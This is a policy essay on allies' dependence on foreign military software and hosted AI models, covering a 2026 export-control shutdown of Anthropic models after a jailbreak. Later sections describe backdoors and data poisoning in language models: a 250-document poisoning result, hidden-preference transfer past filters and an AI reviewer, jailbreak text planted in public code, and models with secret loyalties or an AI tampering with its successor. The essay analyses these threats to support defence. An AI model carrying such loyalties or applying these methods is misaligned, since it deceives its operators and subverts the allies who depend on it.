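This still leaves Israel some way from independence. It needs spare parts from abroad, and the American air force lists it among the countries that the Eglin unit supports with mission data. The Israeli air force's second-in-command told Breaking Defense (2021) that he was looking for a balance between "the US restrictions and the Israeli operational demands". Lockheed still does some of the software work. Chomsky, in *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to advance software modifications*, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon gave the company an $11.4 million contract, paid for by Israel, to continue modifying the Israeli version.

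The arrangement seems to work well. The American head of the programme told Congress in December 2023 that the Israeli jets had high readiness rates, though TWZ's *Israel's F-35I Combat Experience Is Providing Lessons For Future Pacific Fight* notes that he gave no figures. Israel's separate maintenance may be one reason, but a country at war also gives its squadrons priority for people and parts.

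### The data that went to Fort Worth

Partners also worried about the data ALIS sent out. The network tracked the condition of each aircraft and kept each pilot's training and flight logs. According to FlightGlobal, the jets had to send information automatically to Lockheed's hub in Fort Worth, Texas, during and after each flight. Lockheed used this information to predict which parts would wear out and to order replacements. But the company and the American government could also learn from these records when and where another country's jets were flying, and some records contained personal details that national privacy laws protected.

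The Australian defence ministry reviewed the security of ALIS data in 2013. The Pentagon listed the problem as a deficiency only in December 2016, in category 1, the most serious. According to internal American documents obtained by Defense News, the US armed services were "ambivalent" about the issue, and at least two unnamed countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data unless the Pentagon dealt with it. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who had run the programme since 2017, said no one had ever made such a threat to him. Any threats may have been made before his time or to somebody else.

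Some partners wrote temporary software patches to control what data left the country, and Italy worked on its own filter. Most partners also required a way to inspect the traffic before they would approve ALIS for their national networks. On 17 August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed a $26 million contract to build a permanent system, called Sovereign Data Management, that would let partners "review and block messages". A partner could use it to withhold information such as pilots' names or the location and availability of its aircraft.

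Accounts differ on who paid. TWZ's *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions To Stop Jet's Computer From Sharing Their Secrets* reports that the foreign partners covered the full cost. FlightGlobal reports that they contributed $5.5 million and the American services paid the rest. FlightGlobal's account is more convincing because it is itemised, and it suggests that the partners' complaint had become serious enough for Washington to pay most of the cost.

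The partners got a working filter, but the public record contains no independent test of how well it protects them. The first version let a country review and block messages. A later one, due in 2020, was supposed to separate the sensitive parts of a message from the rest. By June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had the system, and Lockheed's programme head said early feedback was positive. The Pentagon still classed the problem as a category 1 deficiency at that point, and Winter could not say when that would change.

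If a partner uses the filter to block maintenance data, its mechanics may have to make extra inspections, and Lockheed may be slower to supply parts. Filtering is even less practical with an AI model hosted abroad, because the secret reports that the partner would most like to hold back are the ones it wants the model to process.

### A European missile that needed American data

Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile that the French call SCALP, but Ukraine could not at first fire it at targets inside Russia. In August 2024 The Times reported that Britain had asked Washington for permission more than a month earlier and was still waiting, according to the Kyiv Independent's *UK waiting for US' approval to greenlight Kyiv's Storm Shadow strikes*. The first such strikes came that November, after President Joe Biden changed American policy.

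Sources disagree about why Storm Shadow, a European missile, needed American approval for strikes into Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Russia Exchange Missile Fire After U.S. Shift* points to components from the United States. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, attributes the restriction to mission-planning software and data that came under American arms export rules. Euromaidan Press' *Long-range strikes into Russia with British Storm Shadow missiles need US permission* explains how such data might matter. The missile compares scans of the ground below it with a stored elevation map, and the United States is thought to own the maps. Without them, the missile would rely on satellite and inertial navigation, making it less accurate and more vulnerable to Russian jamming.

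The data explanation is more persuasive. As Euromaidan Press points out, export rules generally govern the transfer of equipment rather than its use, and the components were already in Ukraine. But maps and target coordinates have to be right for each mission, so whoever provides them has a say in each one.

Later events fit this account. Unnamed American officials told the Wall Street Journal that after Trump took office, the Pentagon began reviewing proposed strikes inside Russia with any Western missile that relied on American targeting data, including Storm Shadow. They said the defence secretary had the final word, and that no strikes were approved until authority passed to the American commander in Europe in the autumn of 2025 (republished by To Vima in Greece as *U.S. Lifts Key Restriction on Ukraine's Use of Western Long-Range Missiles*). Trump called the story "fake news" and said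 the United States had "nothing to do with those missiles" (UNITED24 Media, *US Lifts Key Restriction on Ukraine's Use of Long-Range Missiles*), but he did not explain how Ukraine was finding its targets.

*Ukraine gets green light to attack Russian territory* (2024), by the Polish research centre OSW, offers some evidence of how much the data mattered. Ukrainian strikes on Crimea became much less effective after the United States reportedly limited Ukraine's access to its reconnaissance in June 2024. Russian defences may also have improved, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Breaking Defense reports that Britain agreed in August 2026 to share the missile's blueprints so that Ukraine could build it. That could give Ukraine more missiles, but it would still need maps and targets for them.

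### American software for European drones

The newest of these disputes concerns the Government Reference Architecture, American software that provides a common foundation for operating drones from different manufacturers. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* describes it as open-source on paper, so anyone should be able to read and adapt its code. But developers at two European drone manufacturers told ECFR in May and July 2026 that substantial parts were closed to them. The US Air Force manages the updates and decides how to distribute them. A European government that adopted the software in its current form could not check everything it does on a drone or freely adapt it, and American export rules might limit sales of drones built around it.

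The US Air Force presents the autonomy architecture as a way to open a closed market. It wants to buy a drone from one company and the software that flies its missions from another, and to be able to replace either without replacing the other. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) describes a test in which one drone switched between two companies' software in one flight. In July 2026 the Air Force published the technical standards for this architecture and a related one for mission systems.

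Publishing a standard does not necessarily resolve the manufacturers' complaint, because the standard specifies how new software connects to the rest of the system but need not reveal the code it connects to. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* also mentions shared reference code and a development kit, so outside companies may get more than documents. ECFR does not identify the missing parts, and some of its interviews took place before the July release, so it is hard to tell how much remains closed.

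The Air Force designed the architecture to avoid depending on any one company. An ally could benefit too, by writing its own mission software and connecting it to an American-standard drone. The ally would still rely on the Air Force to maintain the common core, so ECFR wants a multinational body to take over that job.

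## Can a supplier government cut off an ally's access to an AI model?

In June 2026, the US government ordered the company that made two American AI models to stop serving foreigners, and users around the world then lost access to both in a single evening. By contrast, an F-35 squadron cut off from American logistics computers could keep operating for about 30 days.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer limits, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

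Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the US Treasury secretary. It ended on Friday 12 June with a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

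The letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington (11:21 pm in Brussels). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the order was meant to stop attackers but also took the models away from people defending networks.

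On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that they were major American firms and government agencies, and that the permission covered their foreign staff. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Some foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency had it by September, three months after the first selected partners, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026).

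Fable 5 returned with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often than before, and these then go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the US government wider early access to future models and their safeguards. It worked on the fix with the US government and partners including Amazon, and its account mentions no allied government.

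### The reason for the order

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The fullest version of the government's case comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In his view, the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

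Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes this. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check its claim more easily than Sacks's account.

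There is still a reasonable argument for stopping access at once and settling the technical merits later. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, argues that this is the cautious course if officials believe that foreigners could obtain dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic had also described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. But the order fitted the danger poorly, because a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and the order named only foreigners, including the governments of America's closest allies.

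### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it immediately needs a licence to export something. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order applied to every foreigner. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

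Export rules are hard to apply to a hosted model because very little crosses the border. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. American rules do treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department has said in the past that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

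The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which engineers can sometimes do with much effort. The rules still do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release.

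Rozenshtein is a little more sympathetic to the government. He thinks an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might count as controlled technology, but he doubts that all remote use of a model is an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Its passage suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover all such use.

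No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers' notice, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A ruling would have come too late to help in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening even though it thought the order was wrong. An allied customer with a good legal argument would still have lost the service.

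Rozenshtein calls copies of a model's weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. The US government therefore has firmer legal authority to stop a company from sending an ally a copy than to stop the ally from using a hosted model. But a hosted model is much easier to switch off, and a copy that has already reached the ally may be impossible to recall.

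### What would have kept running

Suppose the mid-sized state's intelligence service had been using Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers to rank its reports by urgency. From late Friday night, reports would have arrived unranked, and analysts would have had to read them in order of arrival or guess which were urgent. The service could have switched to Opus 4.8, but Greenberg Traurig warns that customers may need to validate a replacement before they use it. Until the service had validated the older model, it would not have known which kinds of report that model tended to rank too low.

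The June order was a mild case, because Fable 5 was three days old and few organisations can have built much around it. Losing a model after two years of daily use would be more disruptive, particularly if the order also covered the older models.

A sealed copy that needs a constant connection to the supplier could have stopped almost as quickly. A disconnected copy on the ally's own computers would have kept ranking reports throughout the 18 days. But an American order could have stopped the company from sending new versions or repairing a sealed machine. The copy would then have slowly gone out of date, as an F-35's mission data file does.

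### What allies asked for

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, while the models were still offline. On 17 June Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told them and Anthropic's chief executive that it was in both sides' interest that Europeans could "safely use the best AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. The leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" broader access to American models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that such an agreement would let G7 countries use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

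Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and other goods that AI depends on. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, writes that France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and AI models, but he did not get even an informal one. By signing without a guarantee, the EU gave up some of its bargaining power, as Britain did when it signed up to the next phase of the F-35 programme.

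Allies had another chance to raise the matter at NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, written beforehand, reports that an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and she expected them to talk informally on the sidelines instead. The US State Department's cyber bureau was not planning to send anyone.

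The closest thing to an agreement since then is a declaration that the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica signed in San Francisco on 15 November. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* lists Britain, Japan, Australia and South Korea among the signatories, but not the EU. A few days earlier, EU countries had raised concerns about vague definitions and the effect on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The declaration sets up five working groups, creates no treaty obligations and is mostly about protecting technology and supply chains. There is still no public agreement that guarantees any ally access to American models.

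### Coercion or a clumsy response?

Some observers think the episode revealed a new means of pressure. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes frontier models and chips as "new instruments of American influence" and notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses. In June OpenAI also had to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages because of government concerns, and by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's (2026) *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration declined to publish the framework, so an ally cannot plan around its terms.

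Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown. He sees the order as a "kneejerk response" to the jailbreak, and says the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. If Washington wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so without making its own most profitable companies turn off their products. It also wants the allies to build on American AI rather than Chinese, and each shutdown makes it harder to persuade them. Lawfare, an American legal website, reports that the Japanese developer Sakana soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Others suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, in which case the order was not aimed at the allies.

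Reiners is probably right about the motive. Washington attached no demand on any ally to the order, which also hurt American users, and it gave way in under three weeks. His argument about the harm to American business is less reassuring, since that harm was so great only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart. Lutnick's letter of 26 June already listed organisations that could have access, and Washington could just as easily list organisations to exclude. A foreign defence ministry with its own contract is easy to identify, and cutting it off would do far less harm than a worldwide shutdown, so it would be a more practical threat. There is no evidence that Washington has considered this, but Reiners himself says it wants to keep the right to use its dominance "when convenient".

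### Guarantees and mutual dependence

Reiners recommends that Washington guarantee its allies access. The guarantee would have to come from the government, because a legal order would override a company's promise. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how "middle powers" should buy AI from abroad, proposes long-term, government-backed agreements between states and leading developers. These agreements would cover the state's own use and set conditions for private customers. He thinks the technology deal between Britain and the United States came closest to this arrangement, but it has stalled.

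Any guarantee of supply is hard to write because no American government is likely to promise to keep supplying a model that it considers dangerous. Officials defended the June order on that ground, so a guarantee with a broad security exception would have made no difference. A more modest promise to give allied governments some days' notice, show them the evidence and try a smaller remedy before a shutdown might have helped. The eventual fix was a new filter, which suggests that a smaller remedy existed. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review such risks under fixed rules, choose proportionate remedies and eventually recognise allies' reviews as well. Such an agency would protect allies better than a minister's letter, because the next administration could not simply discard it.

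Leicht also wants importing countries to make themselves harder to cut off by bargaining together and using the points in the supply chain that they control. One example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips. If Washington withheld AI models to extract a concession, Europe could threaten to withhold machines or maintenance. Such leverage works best against deliberate pressure, when officials have time to weigh the consequences. It would probably have done little in June, when officials acted within a day of a security warning. Withholding machines would also take effect slowly, because chipmakers would keep the ones they already had, while the ally would lose its hosted model the same night. And a mid-sized state with no company like ASML would have to persuade a neighbour to risk its own trade to help.

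Guarantees and leverage would not help an ally sort the reports that arrive during a shutdown. For uses that matter to national security, Leicht recommends secure data centres under national control, with matching contracts. He also recommends that European allies keep a somewhat weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback, though he accepts that this reduces the risk without removing it. He writes that a country that built and ran everything for itself in peacetime would be "broke by the time wartime comes around".

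### Why inspection does not help

An ally could have examined Fable 5 as closely as it liked and still have lost access to it. Britain's experience comes close to showing this. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The testing took thousands of hours across all the teams involved, yet British users lost access on the same evening as everyone else.

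The institute's access also depended on the US government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

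An ally may be able to tell by inspection whether a model contains a backdoor, but Washington can withdraw the model either way. To keep using a model through a shutdown like the one in June, the ally needs a working copy that nobody abroad can switch off. It could receive the copy at the start or through escrow, in which a third party holds the copy and releases it on agreed conditions. The copy would still contain anything someone had hidden in the weights.

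## How could a hidden behaviour get into a shared model, and who would put it there?

An ally that runs its own copy of a model no longer depends on a foreign company's servers, but it still depends on everyone who contributed to the model's training. One of them may have deliberately given the model a behaviour that the ally does not know about. The sorting model's low ranking of fishing boats near a seabed cable, by contrast, was an accidental fault.

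### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can be a systematic bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

A saboteur might make the sorting model slightly worse at reading the adversary's language, so that it misses some urgent reports more or less at random. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to catch sabotage fairly easily. This is easier for the company, which can compare the model with earlier versions, than for an ally that has seen only the damaged version and might conclude that the model is mediocre.

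Systematic bias consistently pushes a model's answers in the same direction. An intelligence model might always understate the strength of one country's forces, leading a defence ministry to buy too few air-defence missiles. Testers can find this bias by asking many questions on the same subject, which is why Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying kind of subversion. People disagree about what a politically neutral answer would be, but an intelligence service can at least compare a model's old estimates with what later proved true.

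A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally until its camera picks up a particular visual marker, and then fails to engage the target. An enemy who knew the marker could paint it on its tanks. Field trials would not reveal the backdoor unless a tester happened to show the drone that marker.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a hypothetical model that is "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate its principal. If the mid-sized state's sorting model were secretly loyal to the supplier state, it might give a low rank to any report that the supplier was spying on the ally's ministers.

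### A goal instead of a fixed rule

An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response during training, whereas one who plants a secret loyalty chooses only a goal and leaves the model to select the actions that serve it. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model must therefore have some representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity to help, weigh the risk of detection, and find a suitable action.

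A backdoor in the sorting model might lower the rank of every report that contains a certain phrase. A loyal model could instead give a low rank to a report about the principal's spies one day, word a summary of a trade dispute in the principal's favour a few days later, and work normally for the rest of the month. An examiner looking for a trigger would find none, because no fixed phrase or image sets off the behaviour.

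The two can overlap. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, counts a model as secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales for such models: how widely the loyalty is active, and how freely the model chooses what to do. A model that takes one set action after a password is at the narrow end of both, while a model at the broad end treats everything it reads as a possible opportunity to advance the actor's interests.

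There is good evidence only for narrow secret loyalties. Kwon and colleagues report that simple ones can already be trained into open-weight models and can evade auditors who have only black-box access. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal across many situations, but expected that to change soon.

### Through the training data

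Most ways of putting a hidden behaviour into a model involve its training data. An outsider can publish text on the web and hope that a company collects it for pre-training, but cannot control whether the company's filters remove it or whether the model learns the intended behaviour from it. Fine-tuning data gives an attacker more control, but most of it is private, so the attacker usually needs someone inside the company. An attacker could also replace the finished weights with an altered file. The company can guard against this by signing and checking each version.

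Filtering training data can fail to keep out a hidden preference. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers passed a fondness for the United Kingdom from one model to another using training examples stripped of every overt reference to the country. An AI reviewer that had been told exactly how the attack worked still failed to stop it. A fondness for a country is much simpler than a plan to help it secretly, and nobody has shown that the same method can transfer such a plan.

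Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pre-training data, such as 0.1 per cent. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, and more for a larger model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. In the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. These models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean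 text as the smallest ones, but the extra text did not weaken the effect.

The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models on poisoned data so that a trigger would make them give harmful answers. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

For an ally, this means the size of a model's training data offers little protection. But it does not mean that 250 web pages could make the sorting model spy. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that so few documents could make a leading model do something as complex as leaking data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text weakened a related backdoor, and they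 did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that companies normally do before release.

A later experiment suggests that such fine-tuning can remove much of the effect of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how comments planted in public discussions made models favour one of two rivals. Fine-tuning removed more of this bias from larger models, leaving about 40 per cent of it at 65 million parameters and less than 15 per cent at 1.3 billion. But the bias was constant, so the result may not apply to backdoors that need a trigger.

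The largest of these models was also only a tenth the size of the largest that Souly's team trained. There seems to be no public test of pre-training poisoning above 13 billion parameters. Leading models are much larger, so the number of documents needed to poison one is unknown.

### The possible authors

The supplier state might want to gather intelligence, influence the ally's decisions, or be able to disable the ally's systems in a dispute. It might not need to order the company to help. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US executive branch awards AI companies contracts, grants or withholds export licences for chips, and evaluates their models, so a company has reason to anticipate what officials would like. The commentary is about Americans' trust in their own government, but an ally has the same problem. A certificate from American testers is good evidence against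 Chinese tampering but much weaker evidence against tampering by the US government.

The company that makes a model could hide a behaviour in it to serve its own interests. For example, a model that helps a defence ministry compare bids could quietly favour its maker's products. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A model can also favour its owner without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended.

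An insider may be working for a foreign intelligence service or have a personal or political grievance. Engineers who handle the fine-tuning data know which filters it must pass, and their work attracts less attention than an executive's. The prospect of prison deters some insiders. Banerjee and Aarne add a newer kind of insider, an AI system that helps train its successor and tampers with that successor to pass on goals the developers did not intend.

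Finally, an adversary can poison public data without the supplier's knowledge. This requires no access to the company and can be cheap. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that was later used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and could then use that text to bypass the model's safeguards. A state could do this on a much larger scale. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, although a state that attacks an American company risks retaliation if the Americans trace the attack.

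Poisoning by an adversary is the most important case to consider when designing any arrangement between allies, because the supplier and the ally both want to find it. An American company does not want to sell a model that Russia or China has corrupted, and the US government uses the same models itself. The ally's analysts know the adversary's propaganda and read languages that the company's filters may handle badly. They could search part of the training data or suggest likely triggers without treating the company as a suspect.

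The company, the supplier state and an ally may want different things once somebody finds a backdoor. The company might want to repair the model quietly to protect its sales, and the supplier state might want to study the attack before telling anyone. An ally would want to know the same day, because it would have to recheck every report the model had ranked. It would therefore need a contractual right to prompt notice, even if it trusted the supplier's intentions.

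### Crypto AG

Allies have reason to take seriously the risk of tampering by a friendly state. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, describes the purchase using a classified CIA history and a parallel German account. The agencies split the price of about $5.75 million equally and hid their ownership with the help of a Liechtenstein law firm.

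More than 120 countries bought Crypto's machines. The agencies weakened the machines' algorithms so that they could read the messages. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded came from Crypto machines.

The agencies prepared for buyers to inspect the machines. According to the German account, the flaws had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error if anyone found them. When Argentina suspected in 1982 that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, a mathematician whom the agencies had placed in the company flew to Buenos Aires. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and said the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying the company's machines.

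The company's own engineers came closer to the truth than its customers did. Peter Frutiger apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after American codebreakers complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages. Mengia Caflisch, who joined the next year, designed an algorithm so strong that it alarmed the Americans. Executives noticed only after it had gone into 50 machines, which they sold to banks to keep them away from governments. Both engineers could study the design, which a customer testing a finished machine could not do.

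The targets included Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, which Miller lists as NATO members. The Germans were taken aback at how willing the Americans were to spy on all but their closest allies. Dover and Aldrich write in *Cryptography and the Global South* that nearly all the victims were poorer countries outside Europe and North America. The operation was therefore not mainly aimed at allies, but NATO membership did not protect a customer. Britain, by contrast, received intelligence from the operation. A mid-sized state would have to ask whether it would be a target or a recipient.

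The evidence for all this is unusually good. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence services, found the CIA history authentic, though wrong on some details about Switzerland. Dover and Aldrich consider both secret histories self-congratulatory, but note that the Germans wrote theirs partly to correct the American one, which makes the two histories' agreement on the main facts more convincing.

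GPDel assumes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities themselves, and considers it important that they could check the machines' security or even influence their design. It says this is possible only when a supplier develops and builds its equipment in Switzerland, and concludes that the government cannot responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Most allies could not apply that rule to leading AI models, because they have no domestic supplier.

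### Would a friendly state do the same with AI?

There seems to be no publicly known case of a state planting a backdoor in an AI model it gave to an ally. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to find and armed forces have used large AI models for only a few years, whereas Crypto AG operated under secret ownership for almost half a century.

A state's motives are a better guide than the historical record to how it might tamper with an ally's model. Crypto AG gave the Americans information without weakening an ally's forces against the Soviet Union. A backdoor that stopped an ally's drones from firing would damage the common defence, and an enemy who discovered the trigger could use it too. A friendly state therefore has more reason to spy on an ally, or to influence it, than to disable its weapons. If the model runs on an American company's servers, Washington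 may also be able to obtain the ally's reports through a legal demand, without tampering with the model. A disconnected copy removes that easier route, so the temptation to tamper is greater. Such a copy would have difficulty sending secrets home, but it could still subtly influence what the ally's analysts read.

A company or government that planted a backdoor would have a lot to lose if it were discovered. The BND left Crypto AG in the early 1990s because it thought the risk of exposure had become too great. An AI company caught with a backdoor could lose government customers around the world, and the US government could no longer credibly argue that allies should build on American models. An ally with a full copy of the weights would also keep the evidence and could examine it again in ten years with better tools, whereas a company can replace a hosted model overnight.

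Yet the fear of discovery did not stop the CIA, which bought out the Germans and continued the operation until 2018. Dover and Aldrich describe how the journalist James Bamford published an outline of the operation in the early 1980s, and how the company dismissed it as rumour and remained useful to the agencies. Partial evidence may not be enough to make a supplier face consequences. A deliberate backdoor in a shared model is probably unlikely between close allies in peacetime, but an ally would be unwise to rule it out just because the supplier is a friend.

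### What defenders have in their favour

Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties "serious but addressable". They argue that public scrutiny and market pressure can deal with loyalties that a company admits to, but that hidden ones need technical defences. Their research agenda includes building models with known loyalties to practise on, and measuring how well existing defences work against them. They think defenders may be able to use the fact that a secret loyalty always has a specific beneficiary.

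Dave Banerjee compares secret loyalties with misalignment that arises by accident. An accidental goal could be almost anything, but the list of people a model might plausibly be made to serve in secret is short. Banerjee estimates about 25 leading candidates, mostly senior officials and AI executives, or between 500 and 2,000 people counting every insider with access to training. Defenders can test for loyalty to each in turn. They can also try the attacker's likely methods on a model of their own and study the traces, though Banerjee makes only a weak claim that this will work.

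The attacker may also leave traces outside the model. Banerjee expects attackers to use AI systems for the technical work, so somebody has to type instructions in conversations that a company can monitor. If investigators identify the culprit, they can stop that person from trying again, whereas removing one accidental goal does not prevent the next training run from producing another. Different companies' models are also unlikely to share a secret loyalty, so one company's model can check the work of another's.

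An ally can use only some of these advantages. The company holds the records of its employees' conversations, and no ally can prosecute the supplier state. The short list of principals is more useful, since an ally can put the supplier state, the company and the ally's own main adversary at the top. Each test still takes a lot of work. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that testers would need to observe a model in many different situations to tell real favouritism from chance.

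Cross-checking is the most practical of these defences for the mid-sized state. Its intelligence service could give a sample of each day's reports to a second company's model and have analysts read those that the two models rank very differently. This should work well against a dishonest executive or a single insider. It would work less well against the US government if both companies were American, or against an adversary who had poisoned web pages that both companies used for training. Using a second model from another country would help against the US government, but not necessarily against poisoned web pages. Most disagreements between the models would have innocent causes, and analysts would have to read all the reports in dispute to find the few where the cause was not innocent.

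## Whose instructions and values does a shared model follow?

Two companies' models may rank the same report differently simply because each does what its maker trained it to do. Alignment is harder to judge when a model serves several parties, and a shared model serves at least three: the company that wrote its rules, the state that regulates the company, and the ally that uses the model. These parties mostly want the same things. For example, none of them wants the sorting model to report a missile launch that didn't happen. But where they differ, a model can be well aligned with its maker and still be wrong for the ally.

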